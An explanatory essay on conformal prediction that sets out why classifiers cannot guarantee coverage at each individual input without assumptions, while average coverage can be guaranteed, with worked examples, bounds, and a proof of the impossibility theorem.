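# Why coverage guarantees for each single input fail for learned classifiers, and what conformal prediction guarantees instead

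## Prediction sets and two meanings of coverage

A classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as a photograph or a patient's record, to one of a fixed list of classes. Most classifiers return a single label. Some instead return a prediction set, which is a set of labels meant to contain the true one with a stated probability, called the coverage. A guarantee of 90% coverage can mean either that the set contains the true label 90% of the time for inputs exactly like the one at hand, or that it does so 90% of the time over all the inputs the classifier will receive. Conformal prediction is a family of methods that give machine-learning models the second kind of guarantee, but not the first.

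### From class probabilities to sets

For each input x, a neural network computes one number per class, the logit z. A function called the softmax then turns the logits into predicted probabilities, which are positive and sum to one:

q(y|x) = exp(z_y) / (exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K)), for K classes.

The network learns q from labelled examples as an estimate of p(y|x), the true probability of each label y given the input x. Nobody knows p outside simulations.

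*Set-valued classification* (Chzhen, Denis and colleagues, 2021) gives several reasons why an input can have more than one possible label. One photograph in ImageNet, a large benchmark of labelled pictures, shows a banana, an orange and an apple, but its official label is only "banana". A smartphone picture of a plant may show only the flower, so that even a botanist can only narrow the species down to a few. In both cases the data contain one true label per input, but the input does not determine it. A classifier that must name one class will therefore make errors however well it has learned. In medicine or aeronautics such errors may be unacceptable, and a short list of candidates is the better output.

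A prediction set must be small to be useful. A set of all the labels always contains the correct one but gives the user no information, so every method trades set size against error. The simplest compromise is to always return the five most probable labels, as in the ImageNet competition's measure of success, but then a clear picture gets as many labels as a blurred one. If the size can vary, it is informative too. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, interpret a large set as a sign of high uncertainty.

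### Point-wise, average and class-wise coverage

Write X for an input drawn at random, Y for its true label and C(x) for the prediction set at x. The point-wise coverage at a fixed input x is

P(Y ∈ C(X) | X = x),

which for a fixed set is just the sum of p(y|x) over the labels y in C(x). The average coverage is

P(Y ∈ C(X)),

where the input varies as well as the label. The two are closely related, since the average coverage is the mean of the point-wise coverage over inputs:

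P(Y ∈ C(X)) = E[ P(Y ∈ C(X) | X) ].

If there are only finitely many possible inputs, the right-hand side is the sum of the coverage at each input times that input's frequency. Given a target error α, the point-wise guarantee requires coverage of at least 1 − α at every input, while the average guarantee requires only that this weighted mean be at least 1 − α. The point-wise guarantee therefore implies the average one, but the converse fails because the mean can reach 1 − α even when coverage is lower at many inputs. Much of the literature calls point-wise coverage "conditional" and average coverage "marginal".

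These formulas treat the rule C as fixed. When a method builds C from data, the usual definitions also average over random draws of that data.

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, give the example of a doctor who uses age, family history and symptoms to tell each new patient what fall in blood pressure to expect, say 10 to 15 mmHg. Here the outcome is a number and the prediction set is an interval, but the definitions are the same. With α = 0.05, an average guarantee makes such statements right for 95% of the patients who come to the clinic. Barber and colleagues observe that this is no comfort to a patient whose own prediction is wrong. The guarantee can hold even if the statements are wrong for every patient under 25. For example, if those patients make up 4% of the total, zero coverage for them and 99% for everyone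 else gives an average of just over 95%. Coverage can be zero only for a group whose share is at most α, but larger groups can still have low coverage. One patient in five could receive 75% coverage if the others received 100%.

There is also a notion that conditions on the label instead of the input. Class-wise coverage is the chance that the set contains the true label among inputs whose true label is a given class y:

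P(Y ∈ C(X) | Y = y).

Average coverage is the mean of the class-wise coverages, weighted by how common each class is, so a guarantee for every class implies the average guarantee. Again, the converse is false, because a rare class can have low coverage without lowering the average much. *Least Ambiguous Set-Valued Classifiers with Bounded Error Levels* (Sadinle, Lei and Wasserman, 2016) gives an example with two classes whose bell-shaped distributions overlap, where one class accounts for 95% of cases. Sets with good average coverage can then include the common label almost every time it is true, but rarely include the rare label when it is true.

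Class-wise and point-wise coverage are easy to confuse, but neither implies the other. Suppose that 5% of patients have a disease and that the available measurements don't help identify them. Predicting the set {healthy} for every patient then gives 95% point-wise coverage, the strictest kind of guarantee about inputs. Yet class-wise coverage for the sick patients is zero, because the set never contains their true label.

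### The smallest set under each promise

Anyone who knew the true class probabilities could guarantee point-wise coverage. For each input, they would add labels to the set from most to least probable until the probabilities summed to at least 1 − α. The resulting set, called the oracle set, is the smallest with the target point-wise coverage, because no other choice of the same number of labels has a larger total probability.

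*Classification with Valid and Adaptive Coverage* (Romano, Sesia and Candès, 2020) gives an example with three classes whose true probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. For a target of 90%, the oracle set contains the first two labels, since their probabilities sum to 0.9. For a target of 50%, it contains only the first label. This gives 60% coverage, more than required, because a set cannot include part of a label. The paper removes the excess by having the oracle return the empty set at random one time in six and the first label otherwise, which lowers coverage to 5/6 × 60% = 50%. Most users would prefer the extra coverage to an occasional empty set, but the randomised version is convenient in proofs.

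Under the average promise the smallest set looks different. Each label that a rule includes at an input adds one to the size of the set there and adds p(y|x) to the coverage. To reach a given average at the least total size, one should therefore include the labels with the highest probabilities first, wherever they occur, and stop when the average reaches 1 − α. Sadinle and colleagues prove that, apart from complications with ties, the best rule is a single cut-off t for all inputs:

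C(x) = { y : p(y|x) ≥ t }.

This is the threshold set. It uses the same cut-off for every input, whereas the oracle set's cut-off depends on the input.

Suppose, for example, that four in five inputs are easy, with true probabilities 0.99, 0.005 and 0.005, and the rest are hard, with the probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 from above. The target coverage is 90%.

| Rule | Easy inputs | Hard inputs | Average coverage | Average size |
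|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle set | 1 label, 99% covered | 2 labels, 90% covered | 97.2% | 1.2 |
| Threshold set (t = 0.5) | 1 label, 99% covered | 1 label, 60% covered | 91.2% | 1.0 |

The threshold set meets the average target with fewer labels because its higher coverage on easy inputs offsets lower coverage on hard ones. Both rules use the true probabilities, so estimation error plays no part in this. Romano and colleagues make the same criticism of conformal methods that apply one probability threshold to every input, since point-wise coverage can be poor even if the classifier has learned the right probabilities. The threshold set can also be empty, as when ten labels each have probability 0.1 and the cut-off is 0.5. Sadinle and colleagues suggest filling empty sets with an ordinary classifier's prediction, or lowering the cut-offs step by step until no set is empty.

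How large the sets must be to keep the point-wise promise depends on how ambiguous the data are. Chzhen and colleagues compared the two methods on real images, using a network's predicted probabilities in place of the true ones. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, sets with fewer than two labels on average were enough for a very low point-wise error. On ImageNet, aiming for a low point-wise error led to sets with far more than ten labels on average, while the average constraint allowed much smaller ones. They conclude that neither formulation is the correct one and that the choice should depend on the application. That seems right for size, but the case for the average promise is weaker in the clinic, because the errors and the benefits of smaller sets fall on different people.

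Both recipes require p, but a real classifier gives only q. Applying the oracle recipe to q produces the plug-in set, which has no guarantee because q may approximate p poorly. Conformal prediction also starts from q, but chooses the threshold using held-out labelled examples.

### Calibrated probabilities

An obvious response is to improve q. The usual standard for predicted probabilities is calibration. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a network that makes 100 predictions with confidence 0.8, of which about 80 should be correct. This definition covers only the probability of the top label. Under a fuller definition, among all inputs with the same predicted probabilities, each label occurs as often as predicted.

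Calibration describes groups of inputs, not single inputs. Angelopoulos and colleagues point out that a constant prediction can be perfectly calibrated. Suppose 30% of patients have a disease and a classifier gives every patient a probability of 0.3. The classifier is calibrated because 30% of the patients are ill. Yet the true probability might be 0.9 for a third of them and zero for the rest, which would make the prediction wrong for every patient. Calibrated probabilities can thus be far from the true class probabilities at each input, and the oracle set depends on the true ones.

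Neural networks often fall short even of calibration. Guo and colleagues compared a small five-layer network with a 110-layer one on CIFAR-100, a benchmark of small images in 100 classes. The small network's average confidence was close to its accuracy. The deep network was more accurate, but its confidence was well above its accuracy. The remedy that they recommended, temperature scaling, divides all the logits by one positive number T before the softmax:

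q_T(y|x) = exp(z_y/T) / (exp(z_1/T) + … + exp(z_K/T)).

A value of T above 1 flattens the probabilities, and a value below 1 sharpens them. To fit T, we minimise the cross-entropy (the average of −log q_T for the true labels) on labelled examples that were not used in training. This changes neither the network nor the order of the labels, so accuracy stays the same. According to *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026), temperature scaling is still the most popular calibration method, and modern deep classifiers are still often overconfident.

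Temperature scaling can change the plug-in set even when the order of the labels stays the same. With T = 2, predicted probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 become about 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19. The top two now sum to about 0.81 instead of 0.9, so at a target of 90% the plug-in set grows from two labels to three. Whether the larger set is better for a particular input depends on the true label probabilities for that input. Because the same T applies to every input, it cannot correct a network that is overconfident on some inputs and underconfident on others.

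The word "calibration" can refer to temperature scaling or to a step of conformal prediction. Temperature scaling adjusts a classifier's probabilities, while the conformal step leaves them alone and adjusts the threshold that decides which labels enter the set. *On Temperature Scaling and Conformal Prediction of Deep Classifiers* (Dabah and Tirer, 2024) treats the two as separate approaches and studies what happens when one follows the other. They are easy to confuse because both use held-out labelled data, which researchers in both fields call the "calibration set". A classifier described as "calibrated" may have had either its probabilities or its threshold adjusted, so readers need to check which.

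### Why test data do not reveal point-wise coverage

Average coverage is easy to measure by running the classifier on labelled test examples and counting how often the prediction set contains the true label. With 10,000 independent examples and a true average coverage of 90%, the standard error of the measured coverage is 0.3 percentage points.

Coverage for a single input can't be checked in the same way, because a test example comes with only one label, which is either in the set or not. Chzhen and colleagues note that the observer sees only this hit or miss, while the point-wise coverage is the chance of a hit. One outcome is almost no evidence of whether that chance was 0.9 or 0.6. Estimating it would take many new labels for the same input, but datasets rarely provide them, and if inputs vary continuously, the same input never appears twice.

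Suppose one classifier's prediction sets contain the true label with 90% probability at every input, while another's always contain it for 90% of inputs and never for the other 10%. On 10,000 test examples, each classifier's sets will contain the true label about 9,000 times, so an observer can't tell the two apart from the totals. The second classifier's misses fall on particular inputs, but the observer must already have some idea of which inputs belong together to notice this.

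Practical checks therefore pool inputs into groups and measure coverage within each group. Braun, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025) object in *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction* that such checks need many examples per group and depend heavily on how the groups are chosen. With 50 examples in a group and a true coverage of 90%, the standard error of the measured coverage is about four percentage points. Larger groups give more precise estimates, but each estimate is an average that can hide failures within the group. In their ImageNet experiment, Chzhen and colleagues resorted to per-class error rates, which they describe as a weaker quantity than the point-wise error.

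## How errors in predicted probabilities become errors in coverage

The plug-in set follows the oracle recipe with predicted probabilities in place of the true ones. Write q_(1)(x) for the largest predicted probability at x, q_(2)(x) for the next, and so on. The set contains the first m labels in this order, where m is the smallest number with

q_(1)(x) + … + q_(m)(x) ≥ 1 − α.

Chzhen and colleagues note that a rule returning a fixed number of labels depends only on the order of the predicted probabilities, so a classifier with badly wrong probabilities can still produce the right list. The plug-in rule also depends on their values, because their sum determines how many labels it includes.

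Kuchibhotla and Berk (2021), in *Nested Conformal Prediction Sets for Classification with Applications to Probation Data*, call the plug-in set the "naive" set. Their data come from a large city's probation department, which uses forecasts of rearrest to decide how closely to supervise each person. In one of their examples, the estimated probabilities are 0.45 for no arrest, 0.42 for an arrest for a nonviolent crime and 0.13 for an arrest for a violent crime. At a target of 80%, the plug-in set contains the first two outcomes, whose predicted probabilities total 0.87. But if the true probability of an arrest for a violent crime is 0.25, the set has only 75% coverage, and the model's output would not show the shortfall.

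### A bound on the lost coverage

For a set of labels A, write p(A|x) for the sum of p(y|x) over the labels in A, and q(A|x) for the same sum of predicted probabilities. The total variation distance between p and q at x is the largest gap between these sums over all possible sets A. It equals half the sum of the absolute errors:

TV(p, q) = max_A |p(A|x) − q(A|x)| = ½ Σ_y |p(y|x) − q(y|x)|.

The point-wise coverage of the plug-in set C is p(C|x), for which

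p(C|x) = q(C|x) − [q(C|x) − p(C|x)]

≥ 1 − α − TV(p, q).

The first term is at least 1 − α because the rule adds labels until their predicted probabilities sum to at least that level. The bracket is at most TV(p, q) because C is one of the sets in the maximum. Györfi and Walk (2020), in *Nearest neighbor based conformal prediction*, use the same argument but subtract the sum of absolute errors, which is twice the total variation distance.

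In the probation example, suppose the true probabilities of the other two outcomes are both lower than predicted. The distance is 0.12, so the bound is 0.68. Actual coverage is 0.75, which is above the bound because the predicted total exceeded the target by 0.07. Errors can also cancel within the set. Suppose the true probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and the model predicts 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. The distance is 0.1, but at a target of 90% the plug-in set contains the first two labels and covers exactly 90%.

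The bound holds for any distribution, training method and number of classes, as long as the label at x is a fresh draw from p(y|x) that played no part in training. But computing the distance at x requires the true probabilities at x, and with those one could use the oracle set instead. One test label per input is not enough to estimate the distance.

Test data do provide an upper limit on the average distance. A classifier's expected cross-entropy is the entropy of the true labels given the input, which measures how ambiguous the data are, plus the average Kullback–Leibler divergence from p to q, which measures the classifier's error. Since the entropy cannot be negative, the average divergence is at most the cross-entropy. By Pinsker's inequality, the average total variation distance is then at most the square root of half the cross-entropy. With a cross-entropy of 0.02, the average distance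 is at most 0.1. This limit is useless when the data are ambiguous. *Adaptive Cumulative Mass Calibration with Conformal Prediction* (Kazantsev, Moulines and colleagues, 2025) reports a cross-entropy of 1.04 for a temperature-scaled network on CIFAR-100, which gives a limit of 0.72. At a target of 90%, this guarantees average coverage of only 18%. The network is probably much better than that, but we cannot tell from the test loss how much of the 1.04 is ambiguity and how much is error.

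### A calibrated model with uneven coverage

Suppose that two kinds of input are equally common and that the model makes the same prediction for both. The target is 90%.

| Input | True probabilities | Predicted probabilities | Plug-in set | Point-wise coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First kind | 1, 0, 0 | 0.9, 0.08, 0.02 | {1} | 100% |
| Second kind | 0.8, 0.16, 0.04 | 0.9, 0.08, 0.02 | {1} | 80% |

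The model is perfectly calibrated, even in the full sense that covers every label. Among all inputs with this prediction, label 1 occurs 90% of the time, label 2 occurs 8% of the time and label 3 occurs 2% of the time. Yet the plug-in set misses the true label for one in five inputs of the second kind, twice the permitted error. The total variation distance is 0.1 for both kinds, so the lower bound on coverage is 80%. Coverage equals this bound for the second kind. For the first kind, the prediction error is equally large but in the other direction, and coverage is 100%.

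Calibration therefore gives average coverage but not point-wise coverage. Inputs with the same predicted probabilities have the same plug-in set. Under full calibration, the labels in that set occur among those inputs as often as predicted, which is at least 1 − α of the time, so coverage averaged over all predictions is also at least 1 − α. Kazantsev and colleagues treat average coverage of the plug-in set as a separate calibration standard, which they call cumulative mass calibration.

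Calibration of the top label alone, which researchers measure most often, does not guarantee even average coverage. Suppose that the true probabilities of three labels are always 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3, but the model predicts 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Its confidence in the top label is exactly right, yet at a target of 90% the plug-in set contains the first two labels and includes the true label only 70% of the time.

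Any fixed rule that uses only q must return the same set for both kinds of input in the table. To reach 90% on the second kind, it must add a label to both sets, and that label is never right for the first kind. *PICPIs* (2026) gives a more general version of this point for groups of inputs with similar predicted probabilities in two-class problems. It bounds the error in capturing the true probability by how much the true probabilities vary within each group, plus the share of predictions outside all the groups. It limits this variation by assuming either that the model is close to the truth everywhere or that a smoothness condition holds. In the table, the chance of label 1 varies by 0.2 among inputs with identical predictions.

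Conversely, we could recover the true probabilities from exact point-wise sets. Kazantsev and colleagues suppose we have the right set at one input for every target level. If the true probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the set has one label for targets up to 60%, two for targets up to 90% and three above that. The second label's probability is the difference between the two levels at which the set grows, 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3, and the other probabilities follow in the same way. A method that produced exact sets at every input and level would therefore have solved the harder problem of learning p.

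### The selection effect

Random errors reduce coverage even if they average to zero. Suppose an input has two possible labels, each with true probability 0.5. Depending on the training data, the classifier predicts either (0.6, 0.4) or (0.4, 0.6), with equal chance. The estimates are unbiased because each label's predicted probability averages 0.5. At a target of 60%, the plug-in set contains only the label that was assigned 0.6. Its coverage is 50% in both cases, whereas the oracle set would contain both labels and have 100% coverage.

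The loss arises because the rule uses the same estimates to choose the labels and to add up their probabilities. A label whose probability is overestimated is more likely to enter the set early, and the inflated probability then counts towards the total. For a list of fixed length m, the predicted total is on average at least as high as the actual coverage, even if the estimates are unbiased. The sum of the m largest values is a convex function, so the expected sum of the m largest predicted probabilities is at least the sum of the m largest true ones, and no m labels can have a higher true total than that.

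A classifier can be unbiased at an input without being calibrated. Whenever the classifier in this example predicts 0.6 for a label, that label occurs half the time, so the classifier is overconfident even though its errors average zero. If every input were like this one, average coverage would also be 50%. In the earlier table, by contrast, average coverage was right, but coverage was too high for one kind of input and too low for the other.

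### Which way each source of error moves coverage

Overconfidence can lower coverage. Suppose that the true probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and that a network's logits are all twice as large as they should be. The network then predicts about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. At a target of 75%, the plug-in set contains one label and has 60% coverage, while the oracle set contains two and has 90% coverage. At a target of 90%, both sets contain the same two labels, so overconfidence doesn't change the coverage. Underconfidence can add labels to the set, which raises coverage but makes the set less informative.

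Kazantsev and colleagues found that, before any adjustment, the average coverage of plug-in sets on CIFAR-100 differed from the 95% target by 8.1 percentage points. They report only the size of the difference, but coverage cannot exceed 100%, so average coverage must have been about 87%. Temperature scaling reduced the difference to 1.4 points. This suggests that most of the average error came from general overconfidence, which a single temperature can correct. Coverage could still vary a good deal from one image to another.

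**Errors in the tail** matter when there are many rare classes, and they can move coverage either way. A softmax gives every label some probability, and these small amounts add up over a thousand labels. Suppose only ten labels are possible for an image, but the classifier gives them a total probability of 0.8 and spreads the other 0.2 evenly over 1,000 impossible labels. To reach 90%, the plug-in rule must add 500 of the impossible labels. Coverage is then 100%, but a set of 510 labels is useless.

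Suppose instead that the rare labels do share a total probability of 0.2, or 0.0002 each, and that the classifier gives half of them 0.0004 and the other half nothing. The total for the tail is right, but the rule reaches 90% after adding only 250 rare labels. Their predicted probabilities add up to 0.1 and their true probabilities to only 0.05, so coverage falls to 85%. This is the selection effect again, produced by many tiny errors. Coverage therefore rises when the classifier gives the tail too much probability, and falls when it gives the tail too little or when there is noise in how it divides the tail among labels. On iNaturalist, a collection of nature photographs in 10,000 classes, Kazantsev and colleagues measured a difference of 9.6 points from a 90% target, which could mean coverage of either about 80% or almost 100%.

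**Small samples** usually lower coverage. Suppose the true probabilities are again 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the classifier estimates each one as that label's share of a few examples with exactly this input. With one example, it gives probability 1 to that example's label, so the plug-in set contains only that label at any target. On average over samples, coverage is then 0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 46%. At a target of 90%, average coverage is 68% with two examples and 88% with five. It falls short because the classifier gives probability zero to labels that don't appear in the sample. Real classifiers also use examples with other inputs, so they do better than this when neighbouring inputs have similar label probabilities, and may do worse when they don't.

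**A wrong model class** does not contain the true probabilities, and more data cannot remove the resulting error. The direction of the error varies between inputs. For example, if the model in the table ignores the one feature that separates the two kinds of input, its best fit with unlimited data is the average of the two true distributions, (0.9, 0.08, 0.02). Coverage is then too low for one kind and higher than necessary for the other. Other restrictions can also make the model miscalibrated, so the average coverage of its plug-in sets may miss the target in either direction. For instance, a model that can only raise a disease's probability steadily with age will misjudge a disease that is most common in middle age.

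Some developers distort the probabilities deliberately. Kuchibhotla and Berk weighted their training data because failing to foresee a violent crime is worse than a false alarm. In their test data, the model forecast a violent arrest for 17% of people, though only 9% had one. The weighting is sensible for choosing a single forecast, but the outputs no longer estimate p. Suppose the true probabilities of no arrest, a nonviolent arrest and a violent arrest are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and weighting multiplies the violent term by five before rescaling all three to sum to one. The model then predicts about 0.43, 0.21 and 0.36. At a target of 75%, the plug-in set contains no arrest and violent arrest, and covers the true outcome only 70% of the time. Without the weighting, the set would contain no arrest and nonviolent arrest, and would cover the true outcome 90% of the time.

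### A safety margin

If errors reduce coverage, one remedy is to aim higher than the target. Chzhen and colleagues propose adding labels until

q_(1)(x) + … + q_(m)(x) ≥ 1 − α + r,

where r is a positive margin that depends on the number of classes L and the number of examples n. They use r = √(L/n) as an illustration. The bound above then becomes

p(C|x) ≥ 1 − α + r − TV(p, q),

so coverage reaches the target wherever the distance is at most r.

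They do not derive the formula, but a simple case leads to it. Suppose that all n examples have the same input x and that q(y|x) is the share of them with label y. The standard deviation of this share is √(p(y|x)(1 − p(y|x))/n), and the expected absolute error is no larger. Summing over labels and applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

E Σ_y |p(y|x) − q(y|x)| ≤ Σ_y √(p(y|x)(1 − p(y|x))/n) ≤ √(L/n).

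The total variation distance is half the sum on the left, so its expected value is at most half the margin. In this simple case the margin is large enough, at least on average over samples.

In real training sets, however, the n examples are spread over many different inputs. An unusual photograph may resemble none of a million others, yet the formula gives it the same margin as a common one. A neural network's errors also need not shrink like those of a simple proportion as n grows, and errors from a wrong model class do not shrink with n at all. Suppose a CIFAR-100 network trained on 50,000 images predicts 0.98 for a label whose true probability is 0.8. The margin is √(100/50,000), or about 0.045, which raises the required sum from 0.9 to 0.945. The set still contains only that label, so its coverage is 80%. The margin is therefore a rule of thumb, not a guarantee. In the ImageNet test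 by Chzhen and colleagues, some classes exceeded the permitted error even after temperature scaling.

The margin also enlarges the set for every input, including those whose predicted probabilities were already right. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes and 1.2 million training images, the margin is about 0.029. If that extra probability has to come from labels with predicted probabilities of 0.0002 each, the set gains about 145 labels. If n is less than L/α², the required sum exceeds 1, and the only safe answer is to return every label. With 1,000 classes, avoiding this takes more than 400,000 examples for a permitted error of 5%, and more than ten million for 1%.

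Conformal prediction uses held-out examples instead of a fixed margin, but it still leaves errors at single inputs. *A unified theory of conditional coverage in conformal prediction with applications* (Min, Peng and Zou, 2026) divides this error into three parts. The first comes from imperfect learning of the score, which measures how badly a label fits. The second comes from the limited number of held-out examples. The third is a mismatch between the threshold the method uses and the one the particular input needs. In the two-kinds example, unlimited data would remove the first two parts but not the third.

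*A Post-Processing Conformal Prediction Approach for Conditional Coverage via Pivotal Scores* (Laplante, 2026) bounds that mismatch. For independent draws from one distribution, point-wise coverage at x differs from average coverage by at most the largest vertical gap between the cumulative distribution of the true label's score at x and its cumulative distribution over all inputs. In the two-kinds example, if the score is the running total of predicted probabilities up to and including the label, the true label's score is 0.9 for every input of the first kind, for 80% of the second kind and for 90% of all inputs. The largest gap is 0.1 for either kind, so coverage can differ from the average by up to ten percentage points.

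### What smoothness assumptions add

Some theoretical results do give point-wise coverage without knowledge of p, but only as the amount of data grows without limit. Györfi and Walk study a simple classifier that estimates the probability of each label at x by its share among the k training examples nearest to x. The method relies on nearby inputs having similar label probabilities. Increasing k reduces the noise in the shares, which causes an error of order 1/√k, but it also brings in examples farther from x, where the true probabilities may differ. If the probabilities vary smoothly, this second error is of order (k/n)^(1/d), where n is the number of training examples and d is the number of input features.

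They form the plug-in set from these shares, with a margin that goes in the opposite direction from that of Chzhen and colleagues. Their rule stops once the sum reaches 1 − α − t, where

t = ln n × (1/√k + (k/n)^(1/d)).

Lowering the requirement makes the set very unlikely to be larger than the oracle set, and does not reduce coverage in the limit because t tends to zero when k grows at a suitable rate.

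The first half of their main theorem for classification does not assume smoothness. If the inputs have a probability density, then for almost every x, the limiting coverage as n grows is at least 1 − α. This is a strong form of point-wise coverage because it holds for the particular training sample as well as the particular input. *Conformal and kNN Predictive Uncertainty Quantification Algorithms in Metric Spaces* (2025) likewise describes earlier work by Györfi and Walk as asymptotic and conditional on both. But the theorem gives no sample size at which coverage becomes adequate, and Györfi and Walk point out that convergence can be arbitrarily slow without further conditions. Their result therefore does not contradict the impossibility of a point-wise guarantee for finite samples, which Barber and colleagues attribute to the lack of any smoothness assumption.

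To obtain a rate, Györfi and Walk limit how fast the true probabilities can change. Between x and another input z, the change must be at most a constant C* times the 1/d power of the probability that a random input falls within the distance from x to z. The class probabilities may then change quickly where inputs are common but only slowly where they are rare. Under this condition, the expected shortfall in coverage is at most of order

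ln n × (1/√k + (k/n)^(1/d)).

The two terms balance when k is proportional to n^(2/(d+2)), which gives a rate of ln n / n^(1/(d+2)). The chance that the set is larger than the oracle set falls faster than any power of 1/n once ln n is at least 2C*.

These rates are too slow to be much use in practice. With two features, a million examples and k = 1,000, the margin t is about 0.87. At a target of 90%, the required sum drops to about 0.03, and with up to about thirty classes the rule returns only the most common label among the neighbours. Reducing the margin to 0.055 would take about a trillion examples, with k = 1,000,000. The amount of data needed also grows quickly with the number of features, d. Even ignoring the logarithm, halving the error requires 2^(d+2) times as much data, which is 4,096 times as much with ten features. A small colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 features. Natural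 images fill only a tiny part of that space, so their effective dimension may be far lower, but the theorem assumes a density over the full space and does not cover that case. The constant C* is also unknown in practice. If it were 10, the condition ln n ≥ 2C* alone would require about 485 million examples.

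## Why no method can guarantee coverage at every input without assumptions

Györfi and Walk's rates depend on how smoothly the class probabilities vary, which users rarely know. Vladimir Vovk (2012) and Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman (2014) proved that, when inputs are continuous, a method is useless if it guarantees point-wise coverage for any data from a finite number of examples. Angelopoulos and colleagues give a version of the theorem that applies to classification as well as numerical outcomes.

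### The theorem and its cost

Suppose that a method takes n labelled examples, drawn independently from one distribution, and returns a set C(x) for every input x. Its promise is distribution-free and point-wise if, for every distribution of inputs and labels,

P(Y ∈ C(X) | X = x) ≥ 1 − α for almost every x.

As usual, the probability also averages over the n examples, and "almost every" allows exceptions whose total probability is zero. Suppose also that the inputs are continuous, in the sense that no single input has positive probability. The theorem then states that, for every input x and every label y,

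P(y ∈ C(x)) ≥ 1 − α.

The only remaining randomness comes from the examples and any random choices the method makes. The bound is the same whether or not y is a plausible label for x, so at a target of 90%, the set for a clear photograph of a cat must include "submarine" at least 90% of the time.

The expected size of the set is the sum of these probabilities over the K labels:

E|C(x)| = Σ_y P(y ∈ C(x)) ≥ (1 − α)K.

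With 1,000 classes and a target of 90%, the set must contain at least 900 labels on average, even at an input where the oracle set contains one. A trivial method reaches this minimum by ignoring the input and returning all 1,000 labels with probability 0.9 and the empty set otherwise. Its coverage is 90% at every input, but its sets carry no information. When the outcome is a number, the expected length of the prediction interval is infinite.

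The theorem's bound holds for every distribution with continuous inputs, so a method that guarantees coverage at every input for all distributions cannot return small sets on well-behaved data and large ones only on erratic data. Its sets must average at least 900 labels even on data where the classes are perfectly separate.

Tibshirani, Barber and Ramdas (2026), in *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing*, prove that the same bound on set size holds at each individual input that has zero probability of its own but lies within the range of the data, even if other inputs repeat. Suppose that half of a clinic's patients have the same standard record, while the rest have continuous laboratory measurements. A method could learn to return a small set for the standard record, but for each of the other patients it would still have to include 90% of all labels on average.

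### The proof

Let P be an ordinary distribution, x an input, and y a label that is very unlikely at x. Let P′ be an altered distribution that yields an example drawn from P with probability 1 − ε and the pair (x, y) with probability ε.

P produces exactly x with probability zero, so under P′ the input x has probability ε and its label is always y. The guarantee applies to every distribution, including P′, so when the training data come from P′, the method's set at x must include y with probability at least 1 − α.

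But the method can hardly ever tell which distribution its data came from. The chance that n examples from P′ include the inserted pair is at most nε, and if they don't include it, they look exactly like examples from P. The probability that y enters the set can therefore differ by at most nε between the two cases, so on data from P

P(y ∈ C(x)) ≥ 1 − α − nε.

With n = 10,000 examples and ε equal to one in ten million, nε is 0.001. If the coverage target is 90%, the prediction set must then include the label with probability at least 0.9 − 0.001 = 0.899. We can make ε as small as we like while n stays fixed, so the lower bound is 1 − α itself.

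The problem arises because the training data almost surely contain no example at x. Examples near x are informative only if nearby inputs have similar label probabilities, and the guarantee must hold without that assumption. This is true however the method builds its sets, so a larger network or a better score would not help.

Tibshirani and colleagues prove the result through hypothesis testing, treating a prediction set as the list of labels that a statistical test does not reject. Missing the true label is then a false rejection, and the coverage guarantee limits its probability to α. A small set requires a powerful test, one that rejects most wrong labels. Consider a second distribution that agrees with P everywhere except at x, where all K labels are equally likely. Both distributions produce the same training data, because x almost surely does not appear in it. The guarantee also applies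 to the second distribution, so the test can reject a randomly chosen label at x with probability at most α. The prediction set at x must therefore contain at least (1 − α)K labels on average. The argument rests on a principle from classical statistics, that a test has no power to distinguish hypotheses that produce the same data.

### Are the worst cases realistic?

One objection is that nobody expects real data to look like P′. The correct label for a photograph doesn't change from "cat" to "submarine" at one exact arrangement of pixels, so judging a method by such a case may seem unreasonable.

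The theorem matters even if the real data contain no spike. The method has to return the 900 labels even on ordinary data, because its guarantee must also hold for distributions with a spike. Ruling out those distributions would be an assumption about the data.

The same argument works for less contrived distributions, in which the labels change throughout a region of inputs with total probability ε rather than at a single point. A method that promises average coverage of 1 − α within every such region must include each label there with probability at least 1 − α − nε, where n is the number of examples. For 10,000 examples, a region with a probability of one in a million and a target of 90%, this bound is 0.89, so with 1,000 possible labels the prediction set would contain at least 890 on average.

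A region this improbable can still be wide. If an input has ten independent features, each spread evenly between 0 and 1, a cube with a probability of one in a million spans about a quarter of each feature's range. Patients with a rare disease or images from an unfamiliar type of camera could fall in such a region, and the label probabilities could change across it without a sudden jump. The objection is therefore strongest when there are only a few features, or when we know enough about the subject to limit how quickly the label probabilities can change.

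### Assumptions that make the promise possible

The theorem does not apply if the same inputs recur often. A form with five yes-or-no questions has 32 possible sets of answers, and a method can set a separate threshold for each. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that this gives point-wise coverage for any distribution of labels. Each possible input needs at least nine calibration examples for a target of 90%, and at least 19 for 95%. If an input has fewer, the method returns every label for it. A form with ten questions has 1,024 possible sets of answers, so it would need at least 9,216 examples for a target of 90%.

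Digital images are also finite in number, so strictly speaking the theorem does not cover them. But the number of possible 32-by-32-pixel colour images, with 256 levels for each colour, has about 7,400 digits. Almost no photograph appears twice, so a separate threshold for each image would return every label nearly every time. Angelopoulos and colleagues cite later work that extends the impossibility result to inputs that each have a tiny positive probability.

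If label probabilities vary smoothly across inputs, nearby examples can substitute for missing ones. Suppose a user divides the inputs into bins and gives every input in a bin the same label set, with 95% average coverage within the bin. Suppose also that the label probabilities at any two inputs in the same bin differ by at most 0.05 in total variation distance. The coverage at each input then differs from the bin's average by at most 0.05, so it is at least 90% at every input. This guarantee holds for a finite sample, but it depends on the 0.05 bound. The data cannot confirm that bound at every input, because a distribution that violates it only very near a single input would produce the same training data.

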